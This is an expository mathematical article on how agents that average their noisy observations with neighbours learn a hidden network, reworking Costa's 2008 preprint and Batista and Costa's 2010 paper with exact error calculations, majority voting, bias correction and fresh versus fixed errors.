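# Learning a hidden graph from noisy observations by averaging with neighbours

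## The question, the model and its terms

Scientists often want to know the structure of a network they cannot see directly. Biologists test which proteins bind to one another, engineers trace how the machines of the Internet connect, and sociologists ask schoolchildren to name their friends. All of these methods produce errors. Newman (2018), in *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements*, points out that repeated laboratory tests of the same pair of proteins can give different results even under well-controlled conditions, and that each router table used to map the Internet contains only some of its links.

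Several observers often study the same network and talk to one another as they work. A simple way to use each other's findings is averaging, in which each observer moves its estimate towards those of the colleagues it is in touch with, perhaps looks at the network again, and repeats. Statisticians, economists and physicists have studied this kind of averaging for decades, mostly for learning a single number. The question here is whether observers who are learning a whole network become more accurate by averaging than one observer working alone.

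### A network to learn and a network to talk over

A graph consists of nodes and links, each link joining two nodes. Take four nodes with links between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. The adjacency matrix stores this as a table with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if a link joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise:

$$K_*=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&1\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The links have no direction, so each row of the table matches the corresponding column. The diagonal holds zeros because no node links to itself. Learning the graph therefore means deciding whether each of the six pairs of nodes is linked. A graph with 50 nodes has 1,225 pairs.

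The hidden graph stays the same throughout, and no observer ever sees it without error. The observers, called agents in the literature, form a second graph, the communication graph, in which a link between two agents means that they exchange estimates. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is linked to, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has.

The two graphs are easy to confuse, partly because researchers often build both the same way. Costa (2008), in *Complex Systems Modeled by Multiple Interacting Agents*, simulated 20 agents learning a hidden graph of 50 nodes. The agents' network and the hidden graph were both Barabási–Albert graphs, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have many, and both had an average degree of 6. A hub in the agents' network is an agent whom many others hear, while a hub in the hidden graph is a node with many links for the agents to learn.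 Costa had scientists in mind as the agents but also allowed for automated measuring stations, and for books and libraries as passive agents.

### Kinds of mistake

When an agent looks at a pair of nodes, it reports 1 or 0. The error rate $\gamma$ is the probability that a report is wrong, and it is the same whether or not the nodes are linked. Below, $\gamma$ is always less than one half, since an agent that is wrong more often than right would do better to reverse all its reports.

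Using the same error rate for missed and false links is a simplification, and the two rates can be far apart in real data. Newman (2017), in *Network structure from rich but noisy data*, estimated them separately from the phone records of 96 students at a US university, treating eight consecutive Wednesdays as eight observations of one social network. A day's records missed about 58% of real links and showed false links between about 0.4% of unlinked pairs. Even so, more than one in five observed links was false, because unlinked pairs far outnumbered linked ones.

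The same calculation gives a worse result for a symmetric $\gamma$. In Costa's hidden graph, about one pair in eight has a link. At $\gamma = 0.2$, roughly 64% of the links reported after a single look at every pair do not exist.

Mistakes also differ in whether they repeat. Fresh errors are drawn at random each time an agent looks at a pair, so the protein test can give a different answer the second time. Fixed errors recur every time the agent looks at that pair. Friendship surveys probably contain many fixed errors. Newman observes that people apply different standards for what counts as a friend, and a student who doesn't count a lab partner will leave that name out every time the question is asked. Costa lists biases and wishful thinking among the sources of error, which sound like fixed errors, but in the equations every error is fresh.

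Observers can also make the same mistake. For example, if two students pass each other in the street by chance, any two instruments monitoring that street will record the same meaningless encounter. Unless stated otherwise, the agents below make errors independently.

### What one observer can do alone

The lone observer uses only its own reports. For each pair it averages the 0s and 1s it has seen so far:

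$$\langle x\rangle_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the report at look $t$ and $T$ is the number of looks. The result is the raw estimate, a number between 0 and 1. Rounding it at a threshold, usually one half, gives the rounded estimate, which is either "link" or "no link".

Suppose the errors are fresh. If the link exists, each report is 1 with probability $1-\gamma$, so by the law of large numbers the average tends to $1-\gamma$. If the link is absent, a report is 1 only by mistake, and the average tends to $\gamma$. The truth is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the distance between the raw estimate and the truth tends to $\gamma$ in both. The mean absolute error is the average of this distance over all pairs, so it also tends to $\gamma$. Costa derives this limit and scores the simulated agents by the same distance divided by $\gamma$, which makes the lone observer's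 limit 1.

Under this score, more observations make a raw estimate steadier but do not bring it closer to the truth on average. The estimate cannot go above 1 or below 0, so it never overshoots, and its expected distance from the truth is exactly $\gamma$ whether it uses one observation or a thousand.

At $\gamma=0.2$ the raw estimates settle near 0.8 for true links and 0.2 for absent ones, so rounding them at a threshold of one half separates the two. The wrong-pair rate, the share of pairs that the rounded estimate gets wrong, falls towards zero. The table gives the expected values for a lone observer with $\gamma=0.2$.

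| Looks at each pair | Mean absolute error, fresh or fixed errors | Wrong-pair rate, fresh errors | Wrong-pair rate, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.104 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.0004 | 0.200 |

Costa's claim that a lone agent can aim at no better than a limiting error of $\gamma$ holds only for the raw average. An agent that knows $\gamma$ could remove this error even without rounding, by subtracting $\gamma$ from the average and dividing by $1-2\gamma$. No such correction helps when the errors are fixed, because every later report repeats the first.

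One half is not always the right threshold. In the phone data, a true link would show up on only three or four of the eight Wednesdays on average, so a threshold of one half would reject most true links. Newman's method uses the two error rates and the rarity of links to set the threshold, and it accepts a link seen on at least two Wednesdays.

### The rule for averaging while looking

In Costa's model the agents look and average in the same round. Each agent keeps a running total for every pair of nodes. In each round it makes a new observation, averages that half-and-half with the mean of its neighbours' current estimates, and adds the result to its total. Its estimate is the total divided by the number of rounds. In symbols, with $S_i(t)$ for the table of totals that agent $i$ holds after round $t$, $K_i(t)$ for its estimate, $X_i(t)$ for its observation in that round, and $k_i$ for its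 number of neighbours:

$$S_i(t)=S_i(t-1)+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j\ \text{neighbour of}\ i}K_j(t-1)+\tfrac12 X_i(t),\qquad K_i(t)=\frac{S_i(t)}{t}$$

In the first round the neighbours have no estimates to pass on, so each agent's first total is its own report. Every later round adds a number between 0 and 1 to the total, so the total divided by $t$ is always between 0 and 1.

In a simple example, three agents, P, Q and R, are looking at a pair of nodes that is linked. P talks to Q and Q talks to R, but P and R have no contact. In round one, P and R report 1 and Q reports 0, and these are their first totals. In round two, P reports 1, and Q and R report 0.

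- P's new total is its old 1, plus half of Q's 0, plus half of its new 1, which makes 1.5 and an estimate of 0.75.
- Q's is its old 0, plus half of the mean of P's and R's estimates (both 1), plus half of its new 0, which makes 0.5 and an estimate of 0.25.
- R's is its old 1, plus half of Q's 0, plus half of its new 0, which makes 1 and an estimate of 0.5.

Without averaging, the estimates would have been 1 for P, 0 for Q and 0.5 for R. On this particular draw, averaging helped Q, hurt P and made no difference to R. Its effect on the expected error has to be calculated.

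Costa made the weight on the neighbours a parameter and set it to 0.5, which gives the half-and-half split. A new observation therefore counts for half in the total, whereas a lone observer counts it in full. Batista and Costa returned to the problem in a 2010 journal article, *Knowledge acquisition by networks of interacting agents in the presence of observation errors*.

### One look or many

Most of the theory about neighbour averaging grew out of a different set-up. DeGroot (1974) described a group whose members each hold an opinion about some unknown quantity and reach a consensus by pooling. The opinion can be a whole probability distribution or a single estimate. In the version that Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyse, every agent starts with one noisy signal, and all that happens afterwards is averaging:

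$$p(t)=T\,p(t-1)$$

Here $p(t)$ lists the agents' estimates at time $t$. $T$, which now denotes a matrix rather than the number of observations, contains the weight each agent gives to each other agent, and each of its rows sums to 1. The agents receive no new information after the start.

Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey for mathematicians, treat a case that almost exactly matches the problem for a single pair of nodes. The truth is 0 or 1, and each agent receives one signal, which is right with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. This corresponds to $\gamma=\tfrac12-\delta$. They count an agent as having learned the truth if its final estimate rounds to the right value, so the estimate need not be close to 0 or 1.

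Under certain conditions on the communication graph, the agents settle on a common value, a weighted average of their starting estimates. An agent's influence weight is the share its observations have in that value. Unequal weights waste information, and this loss is measured by the effective number of observers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared influence weights. Four agents with a weight of 0.25 each count as four observers. If one has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, they count as about 1.9.

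In a repeated-look model, by contrast, observations keep arriving. Economics and engineering have other such models besides Costa's. Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011), in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, study one in which each agent receives a new private signal every period, updates its own belief by Bayes' rule, and then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs. If the signals stop, the rule becomes DeGroot's. An agent applying Bayes' rule needs to know how likely each signal is under each possible truth, whereas Costa's agents only add and average. Other models, such as the one in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), let the truth change over time, which is unnecessary when the hidden graph stays fixed.

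Costa's 20 agents look for 300 rounds and collect 6,000 reports on every pair of nodes, compared with 20 in a set-up where each agent looks once. The extra reports add information only if the errors are drawn afresh each round. If the errors are fixed, every later round repeats the first and the group learns nothing more.

### What "better" means

The question must specify a baseline, a score and a number of observations. The natural baseline is a lone observer with the same error rate who has made as many observations as each member of the group. Harder baselines to beat are the group's most accurate member, when error rates differ, and an outsider who has everyone's reports and weights them properly.

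The choice of score matters because a lone observer does very differently under the two. Its mean absolute error stays at $\gamma$ forever, but with fresh errors its wrong-pair rate falls close to zero if it looks long enough. At $\gamma=0.2$ and 300 looks, the chance of misjudging a given pair is below one in $10^{20}$. A group has no room to improve on that, so any gain must come in the early rounds. With fixed errors, the lone observer learns nothing after its first look, so a group of independent observers could keep an advantage permanently.

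The evidence comes from exact calculations and simulations of agents learning a graph, theorems about DeGroot's rule and related rules with repeated observations, field data in which several people describe the same real network, and experiments with human participants and with language-model agents.

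## Exact calculation of the error of a group that averages

Costa argues that talking to neighbours should help because an agent that mixes its own report with its neighbours' estimates ends up with an error of at most $\gamma$. The update rule is simple enough that we can check this by hand. The argument is wrong for the score Costa uses, though averaging does help under other scores. Derivations without a named source are original to this section.

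### Every estimate is a weighted average of reports

The three agents are again P, Q and R, with Q in the middle. After two rounds, P's raw estimate gives weight 1/2 to P's first report, 1/4 to Q's first report and 1/4 to P's second report. Q's raw estimate gives weight 1/2 to Q's first report, 1/8 to each of P's and R's first reports, and 1/4 to Q's second report. With the reports from the earlier example, these weights again give 0.75 for P and 0.25 for Q.

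The same unrolling works for any communication graph and any number of rounds. Fix one pair of nodes, and let $K(t)$ be the list of all the agents' estimates for that pair after round $t$, and $X(t)$ the list of their reports in that round. Let $B$ be the matrix that averages over neighbours: row $i$ has $1/k_i$ in the column of each neighbour of agent $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Costa's rule is then

$$K(t)=M_t\,K(t-1)+\frac{1}{2t}X(t),\qquad M_t=\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)I+\frac{1}{2t}B$$

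where $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting the rule into itself until only reports remain gives

$$K(t)=M_t\cdots M_2\,X(1)+\sum_{s=2}^{t}\frac{1}{2s}\,M_t\cdots M_{s+1}\,X(s)$$

with no matrices in front of $X(t)$ in the last term. The estimate is a sum of reports, each multiplied by a weight. No weight is negative, and for each agent the weights add up to 1. They do so in round one, when the only weight is the 1 on the agent's own report. In each later round, $M_t$ scales the old total down to $1-\frac{1}{2t}$ and the new report adds the missing $\frac{1}{2t}$.

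### Equal error rates

A raw estimate $K_i$ is at most 1 for a linked pair, so its absolute error is $1-K_i$, and at least 0 for an unlinked pair, so its absolute error is $K_i$. In both cases the error is a linear function of the estimate, so the error of a weighted average of reports is the weighted average of the reports' errors. Each report has an expected error of $\gamma$, so their weighted average also has an expected error of $\gamma$.

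So if all agents have the same error rate, the expected mean absolute error of every agent is exactly $\gamma$, after any number of rounds and on any communication graph. The argument doesn't assume that errors are independent, so the result holds for fresh errors, fixed errors, and errors that all agents share.

Costa puts an agent at the centre of a star, surrounded by neighbours who have been looking for a long time and do not listen to it. For a real link, the neighbours' mean has settled at $1-\gamma$. If the central agent sees the link, its half-and-half mix is $(1+1-\gamma)/2$, which is wrong by $\gamma/2$. If it misses the link, the mix is $(0+1-\gamma)/2$, which is wrong by $\tfrac12+\gamma/2$. This second error is well above $\gamma$, so Costa is wrong to conclude that the error never exceeds $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.2$ the two errors are 0.1 and 0.6. The agent makes the first 80%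 of the time and the second 20% of the time, so its average error is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$, the same as without averaging. Costa's simulated errors were still below $\gamma$, so something other than the averaging must explain them.

Braca (2013), in *Running Consensus for Decentralized Detection*, studies a related rule in which sensors take a new measurement and average with one another in every time slot, and also finds that the expected value of each sensor's estimate equals the mean of a single measurement. For a linked pair of nodes that mean is $1-\gamma$, and averaging does not bring it to 1.

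The familiar finding that the average of several guesses beats the typical guess depends on people erring in both directions. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 90 and 120, their errors are 10 and 20, but the average of their guesses is off by only 5. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, a paper on how people pool judgements, uses the term "bracketing" for estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. When they do, the average must have a smaller absolute error than the average judge. Bracketing is impossible when the truth is 0 or 1, because no estimate can be below 0 or above 1. If two agents give estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 for a real link, their errors are 0.4 and 0.1, and their average of 0.75 has an error of 0.25, which equals the average of their errors.

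### Unequal error rates

When the error rates differ, the same reasoning makes each agent's expected error a weighted average of the agents' rates, with the weights it gives their reports. Write $\gamma_i$ for the error rate of agent $i$ and $e_i$ for the value its expected error approaches. The update rule leaves the expected errors unchanged when

$$e_i=\tfrac12\gamma_i+\tfrac12\,(\text{mean of } e_j \text{ over the neighbours } j \text{ of } i)$$

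The errors converge to this solution from any starting values, because each round multiplies their largest distance from it by at most $1-\frac{1}{2t}$ and the product of these factors goes to zero.

Half of each agent's long-run error therefore comes directly from its own rate. The agents do not end up equally accurate, even in a connected group. What the group does have in common is an average. Multiply the equation by the agent's degree $k_i$ and add up over all agents. In the last term each $e_j$ then appears once for every neighbour agent $j$ has, which is $k_j$ times, and the sum reduces to

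$$\frac{\sum_i k_i e_i}{\sum_i k_i}=\frac{\sum_i k_i\gamma_i}{\sum_i k_i}$$

The right-hand side is the degree-weighted mean of the error rates, in which an agent with ten neighbours counts ten times as much as an agent with one. Batista and Costa derive this mean in their analytical solution for the overall error. Under the half-and-half rule, the mean is exact when the agents' errors are also weighted by degree. The plain average of the agents' errors can differ from it unless all agents have the same number of neighbours.

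Suppose Q, in the middle of the path, has an error rate of 0.1, and P and R have rates of 0.3. The degree-weighted mean of these rates is 0.2. The long-run errors are 0.167 for Q and 0.233 for P and R. Their degree-weighted mean is also 0.2, but their plain average is 0.211. In Costa's simulations, individual errors also differ, and the least accurate agent has the largest.

Every agent reaches a degree-weighted mean if averaging continues without new observations. In the one-look set-up that Mossel and Tamuz analyse, an agent's influence weight is the long-run share of time that a random walker on the communication graph spends there. If agents weight themselves and their neighbours equally, each agent's weight is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, including itself. For P, Q and R the weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, a 2025 survey, explains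 these weights as measures of social influence, which an agent gains when influential agents listen to it. In Costa's model the agents also approach a common value as the weight on neighbours rises from one half towards 1.

| Agent | Expected error alone | Long-run error, Costa's half-and-half rule | Long-run error, one look and then averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Q | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
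| R | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.214 |

Q loses under both rules, and P and R gain. In general, an agent's expected error is a weighted average of the rates in its group, so averaging can never help the most accurate agent or hurt the least accurate one. In a connected group with unequal rates, it always hurts the most accurate agent. Agents in between may gain or lose, depending on whom they hear.

### Squared error

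Mean absolute error treats one estimate that is off by 0.6 as no worse than six estimates that are off by 0.1. Squared error penalises the large miss more, and under that score pooling does help. With a common error rate, the expected squared error of a raw estimate splits into a fixed part and a part that depends on the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(K_i-x_*)^2\big]=\gamma^2+\gamma(1-\gamma)\sum_r w_r^2$$

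Here $x_*$ is the truth, 0 or 1, and $w_r$ is the weight on report $r$. The formula assumes that the reports are independent. The first term, which is the same for everyone, is the square of the bias, the distance between the average estimate and the truth. The second is the variance, or scatter, of the estimate, which shrinks when the weight is spread over more reports.

At $\gamma=0.2$ the fixed part of the squared error is 0.04 and the variance of a single report is 0.16, so an agent that looks once has a squared error of 0.2. Averaging nine reports with equal weights reduces it to 0.058, and no number of reports can reduce it below 0.04. A lone observer whose errors are independent from one look to the next can get the same reduction by looking nine times.

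Costa's rule gives much noisier estimates than weighting all the group's reports equally would. If all 20 agents talk to one another throughout the 300 rounds, unrolling the rule to find the weights shows that each agent's estimate has the same variance as an average of about 840 equally weighted reports. That is nearly three times the 300 reports a lone observer collects, but only about a seventh of the group's 6,000. The loss occurs because agents keep half the weight in each update for themselves, and the part they share gives too much weight to reports from the early rounds.

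### Rounding and rescaling

Pooling cannot remove the bias, but rounding does, for a group just as for a lone observer with fresh errors. For equally weighted reports, rounding at one half is a majority vote. Le, Levin and Levina (2017), in *Estimating a network from multiple noisy realizations*, use this vote as a starting point for recovering a brain network from scans of many patients, each scan being a noisy version of the same underlying network. They call it a consistent estimate when the rates of false and missed links are below one half, meaning that it converges on the true network as scans accumulate. With $n$ reports, $n$ odd, the probability that the vote on a given pair is wrong is the probability of more than $n/2$ errors:

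$$\sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{m}\gamma^m(1-\gamma)^{n-m}$$

A hidden graph with 50 nodes, 150 links and 1,075 unlinked pairs is about the size of Costa's. At $\gamma=0.2$, observing every pair once finds 120 of the true links, misses 30 and adds 215 false ones, so about 245 pairs are classified wrongly.

A majority of nine independent looks is wrong with probability 0.0196, which leaves about 24 wrong pairs, 21 of them false links and 3 missed links. Because links are rare, a threshold somewhat above one half would give fewer errors. Nine agents looking once each have the same error as one agent looking nine times, but they finish in one round instead of nine.

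To get the whole graph right takes longer. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) contains a general guarantee for any procedure that asks $L$ yes-or-no questions and gets answers with fresh errors. If it repeats each question $r$ times and takes the majority, every majority answer is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $r$ is odd and

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{2\ln(L/\delta)}{(1-2\gamma)^2}$$

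For 1,225 pairs, $\gamma=0.2$ and a 95% chance of no mistakes, this bound gives 57 observations per pair, but by the binomial formula 35 are enough. Nine agents who pooled all their observations would each need about four per pair.

Majority voting, like raw averaging, does not protect the most accurate agent. Suppose P, Q and R each make one observation and average until they agree. Their weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so any two of them outweigh the third, and the rounded value is the majority. It is wrong 13.2% of the time, which is much better than the 30% error rate P and R have on their own but worse than Q's 10%. Someone who knew all three error rates would follow Q even when P and R both disagreed with it, because such disagreements occur with Q right in 8.1% of all cases and with Q wrong in only 4.9%.

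An agent that knows $\gamma$ can also remove the bias, as a lone observer can, by rescaling the raw estimate $x$ to $(x-\gamma)/(1-2\gamma)$. *Estimation of Subgraph Densities in Noisy Networks* (Chang, Kolaczyk and Yao, 2018) uses the same correction, with separate rates for false and missed links, to estimate the share of all pairs that are linked. In the 50-node example, one look gives 335 apparent links, or 27.3% of pairs, and the correction turns this into the true share, 12.2%.

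Rescaling a single report increases the error for individual pairs, because it also stretches the scatter. A report of 1 becomes 1.33 and a report of 0 becomes −0.33, and the mean absolute error rises from 0.2 to 0.53. But rescaled estimates can fall on both sides of the truth, so bracketing is possible again and averaging now lowers the absolute error. The table gives the expected scores at $\gamma=0.2$ for independent reports with equal weights, whether they come from one agent or from several.

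| Reports on each pair | Mean absolute error, raw | Squared error, raw | Wrong-pair rate, rounded | Mean absolute error, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.058 | 0.218 |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.179 |
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.046 | 0.0004 | 0.105 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling requires an estimate of $\gamma$, which a single noisy copy of the graph does not provide. Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably recover the number of links from one copy if the error rates are unknown, partly because a graph seen with low error rates can produce exactly the same data as the graph with links and gaps exchanged, seen with high ones. Two or three independent copies solve the problem. Two are enough if there is a single symmetric error rate below one half, because they disagree on a share $2\gamma(1-\gamma)$ of all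 pairs, and an observer who counts the disagreements can solve for $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.2$ the share is 32%, or 392 of the 1,225 pairs.

### Fixed errors

In the cases so far, a lone observer who looks for long enough can match the group under every score. This no longer holds when errors are fixed, meaning that every look repeats them. Computer scientists call such errors persistent noise, the term used in *Towards a Query-Optimal and Time-Efficient Algorithm for Clustering with a Faulty Oracle* (2021). A lone observer of the 50-node graph keeps its 245 wrong pairs however long it looks. It also cannot learn its error rate by comparing two looks, because they are always identical.

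Nine observers whose fixed errors are independent can do much better. If they average their reports with equal weights and round the result, they get about 24 pairs wrong, the same as with fresh errors. This is the only lasting advantage a group has over a single observer with the same error rate.

Agents who follow Costa's half-and-half rule do not get this advantage once they round. In every round an agent puts half of its new weight on its own report, which also comes back to it through its neighbours' estimates. The total weight on its own report starts at 1, so it always stays above one half. If that report never changes, it decides which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. When nine agents all talk to one another, each in the long run gives its own report a weight of 0.53 and each of the other eight reports a weight of 0.06. An agent that wrongly sees a link will still round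 to "link" when the other eight see none, and every agent keeps its 245 wrong pairs for ever.

The colleagues' reports still improve each agent's raw estimate, reducing its squared error from 0.2 to about 0.09, but they don't move it far enough to cross the threshold. The agents would follow the majority on every pair if the weight on neighbours were above 8/9 instead of one half, or if they looked once and then averaged with equal influence until they agreed. Mossel and Tamuz prove that equal influence gives the best chance of rounding to the truth when all agents are equally accurate.

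A lone observer with fixed errors can get below $\gamma$ if it knows something about the shape of the hidden graph and doesn't judge each pair separately. In the clustering problem with a faulty oracle, the nodes fall into groups and each question is whether two nodes belong together. If nodes 1 and 2 are in the same group, then for any node 3 the true answers for 1 and 3 and for 2 and 3 must match. At an error rate of 0.2 the reported answers will then match 68% of the time, so with many nodes to serve as the third, an observer has plenty of evidence about nodes 1 and 2 without asking about them twice. Le and colleagues use community structure in brain networks in a similar way. Averaging with neighbours doesn't use such regularities, because it handles every pair separately.

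Real observers seem to make both fresh and fixed errors. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses from three competitions at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated the number of objects in a large transparent container. Many people guessed more than once. The average of ten guesses by one person was less accurate than the average of two guesses by different people. The researchers estimated that the variance of people's fixed, personal errors was about twice that of their fresh ones. Guessing a number is a different task from reporting a link, so the ratio may not carry over.

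A lone observer gains more from averaging two of its own guesses if it waits between them, because its errors become somewhat less alike over time. In the casino data, averaging a person's first two guesses cut the squared error by 16–18% when the person made both at once, and by about 30% when more than five weeks lay between them. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which catalogues biases in human and machine judgement, gives the random share of a person's own error as at least 0.20 for immediate second guesses and at least 0.49 after three weeks.

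Language models can be close to the fixed extreme. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models predict how individual voters would vote, and ran each prediction five times. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not change the error for the worst-served group by a statistically detectable amount.

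Averaging with other observers removes an agent's fixed errors only if the others do not make the same ones. The casino visitors also shared errors. In 2015 their typical guess (the geometric mean of more than 400,000 entries) was 86% too high.

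## Simulations of agents learning a graph together

If averaging leaves the expected error of equally accurate agents at exactly $\gamma$, a simulation should show errors of about $\gamma$. Costa reported smaller errors in a preprint of July 2008. Batista and Costa rewrote the paper the following spring, with a different averaging rule, a different score and a weaker conclusion. *Physical Review E* published their version in July 2010.

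### Errors below γ in the preprint

Costa ran the 20 agents for 300 rounds at $\gamma=0.2$ on a single randomly generated communication graph. At the end, the agents' errors were nearly identical and, according to Costa, all smaller than $\gamma$. In the abstract, Costa describes this as "an overall improvement in the quality of the estimated models" and attributes it to the averaging.

The star argument cannot explain the improvement, because the central agent's expected error in any one round is still 0.2. More rounds do not help either. For a real link, the agent's half-and-half mix is 0.9 four times in five on average and 0.4 otherwise, so its running average settles at 0.8, as a lone observer's does. The number of neighbours makes no difference, because they have all already settled at 0.8.

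A more likely cause is the way the simulation started, though this is an inference, since Costa does not state the starting values. The expected error is exactly $\gamma$ only if each agent's first total is its own first report, counted in full. Suppose instead that the program set every estimate to zero before round one. Each agent would then average its first report with its neighbours' zeros and start with half a report. The weights on the reports would add up to less than 1 from then on, and the shortfall $d_t$ after $t$ rounds would shrink only slowly:

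$$d_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\Big(1-\frac{1}{2s}\Big)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi t}}$$

After 300 rounds it is still 0.033. The missing weight pulls every estimate towards 0, which means "no link". In a sparse graph that is usually the right answer. An agent that answered "no link" for every pair without looking would have a mean absolute error of only 0.122, the share of pairs that are linked. With $\rho$ for that share, the expected error is

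$$\gamma-d_t\,(\gamma-\rho)$$

which comes to 0.1975 at round 300. The error falls below $\gamma$ whenever the share of linked pairs is smaller than $\gamma$, and it would rise above $\gamma$ in a denser graph. A lone observer that starts with an empty total has no such shortfall, so a comparison of the two would seem to show a benefit from talking.

Other details could have lowered the reported errors too. Costa's score averages over all 2,500 cells of the adjacency matrix, including the 50 on the diagonal. If the program never placed errors on the diagonal, every agent's score would be 2% lower, whether or not it communicated with others. The printed formula also divides by $\gamma$, which is puzzling because a score below 0.2 would then mean a mean absolute error below 0.04, which no average of these reports could reach. Costa presumably meant either a score below 1 or an error without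 the division. Chance is unlikely to explain the low errors, because with 1,225 pairs it changes one agent's score by about 0.001 at most.

### The revised rule

Batista and Costa dropped the star argument and the claim of a general improvement. They write only that agents who hear from their neighbours get "an altered quality of estimation", and their conclusion mentions different errors instead of the smaller errors mentioned in the preprint's. They do not explain the change.

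They also changed the rule. An agent now averages its total half-and-half with the mean of its neighbours' totals, and then adds its new report in full instead of at half weight:

$$S_i(t)=\tfrac12 S_i(t-1)+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j\ \text{neighbour of}\ i}S_j(t-1)+X_i(t),\qquad K_i(t)=\frac{S_i(t)}{t}$$

With the same reports as before, P and Q, the first two of the three agents in a line, again end round two at 0.75 and 0.25. The third agent, R, ends at 0.25 instead of 0.5, because Q's 0 has replaced half of the 1 that R reported in round one.

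Starting from zero does no harm under this rule. Each round adds the weight of one full report, so after $t$ rounds the weights sum to $t$, and the weights in the estimate sum to 1. The expected error is therefore $\gamma$ from the first round on. This fits the disappearance of the improvement but doesn't prove that the starting values caused it.

The new rule also wastes much less information. When 20 agents all talk to one another for 300 rounds, each estimate varies as little as an average of about 5,500 of the 6,000 reports, compared with about 840 under the old rule. The mean absolute error, which the papers use as their score, is the same under both rules, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

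The new simulations had 50 agents with an average of 9.4 neighbours each. In one communication graph, every pair of agents had the same chance of a link, which makes extreme hubs rare. The other was again a Barabási–Albert graph. The hidden graph, the 300 rounds and $\gamma=0.2$ were unchanged. When all the agents had the same error rate, their errors were again very similar, and Batista and Costa found no major difference between well-connected and poorly connected agents.

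### One agent with a different error rate

Both versions then give one agent half or twice the error rate of the rest, and repeat the simulation with that agent at each position in the communication graph. The group's overall error changes in proportion to the number of neighbours the odd agent has. For the degree-weighted mean of the agents' errors, which Batista and Costa use as their overall error, the relation is exact. If the odd agent $j$ has error rate $\gamma_j$ and everyone else has $\gamma$, the overall error is

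$$\gamma+(\gamma_j-\gamma)\,\frac{k_j}{\sum_i k_i}$$

The fraction is the odd agent's share of all neighbour relations in the group. With 50 agents and an average degree of 9.4, the denominator is 470, so an agent with 20 neighbours has a share of 4.3%. If its error rate is 0.4 and the other agents' is 0.2, the overall error rises only to about 0.2085. The effect is stronger in a smaller group. In the preprint's group of 20 agents, the hub has 15 neighbours and the denominator is 120, so a hub with an error rate of 0.4 raises the degree-weighted error from 0.2 to 0.225.

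The random graph and the hub-dominated graph gave the same results, as they had to, because the formula depends on the communication graph only through its degrees. Here the simulation usefully checks the algebra but adds no separate evidence about networks.

Both versions also report a case in which the effect grows faster than the degree. In the preprint, agents give more weight to neighbours with more links, so an agent's influence is proportional to its degree times the sum of its neighbours' degrees, which grows roughly with the square of its degree. In the revised version, the weights stay equal, and the odd agent's error rate rises with its degree, from $\gamma$ for the least connected agent to 1 for the most connected. An agent with an error rate of 1 always reports the opposite of the truth.

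The table applies the formula to the group of 50. For the last column it assumes that degrees range from 5 to 30.

| Neighbours of the odd agent | Overall error, odd agent at 0.4, others at 0.2 | Overall error, odd agent at 0.2, others at 0.4 | Overall error, odd agent's rate rising with degree, others at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.202 | 0.398 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.396 | 0.203 |
| 20 | 0.209 | 0.391 | 0.220 |
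| 30 | 0.213 | 0.387 | 0.251 |

In this last case the two kinds of communication graph do give different results. For an odd agent with a given number of neighbours, the overall error is higher in the random graph. Batista and Costa attribute this to the stronger influence of hubs in the Barabási–Albert graph, but judging by their formula, it more likely comes from how they assigned the error rates. An agent with 15 neighbours has close to the most neighbours in a random graph, so it gets an error rate close to 1. In a graph whose largest hub has 30 neighbours, an agent with 15 is less than halfway up the range and gets about 0.5.

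### Differences that fade

Batista and Costa also looked at individual agents in communication graphs of 300 agents with an average degree of 4.7. The best-connected agent had an error rate of 0.4, and the others had a rate of 0.2. The best-connected agent had the largest error. Agents close to it did worse than distant ones, and agents with many links were less affected than agents with few.

Under the revised rule these differences are temporary. Half the weight of a new report passes to the neighbours after one round, and half of what remains after the next, so each report soon spreads through the whole group. Only the reports of the last few rounds remain concentrated near the agents who made them, and their share of the estimate shrinks as one over the number of rounds. In the example with 20 neighbours, the odd agent's expected error at round 300 is about 0.0013 above 0.2085, the value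 all the agents approach. At round 3,000 the gap would be about 0.0001.

So a well-connected agent is protected only for a while. In the long run, every agent in a connected group has the same expected error, unlike under the preprint's rule.

The gaps can last much longer when the group splits into communities. In another experiment, Batista and Costa divided 100 agents into five equal communities and gave agents in one community an error rate of 0.4 and all others a rate of 0.2. When they added links inside the inaccurate community, agents in the other four got worse.

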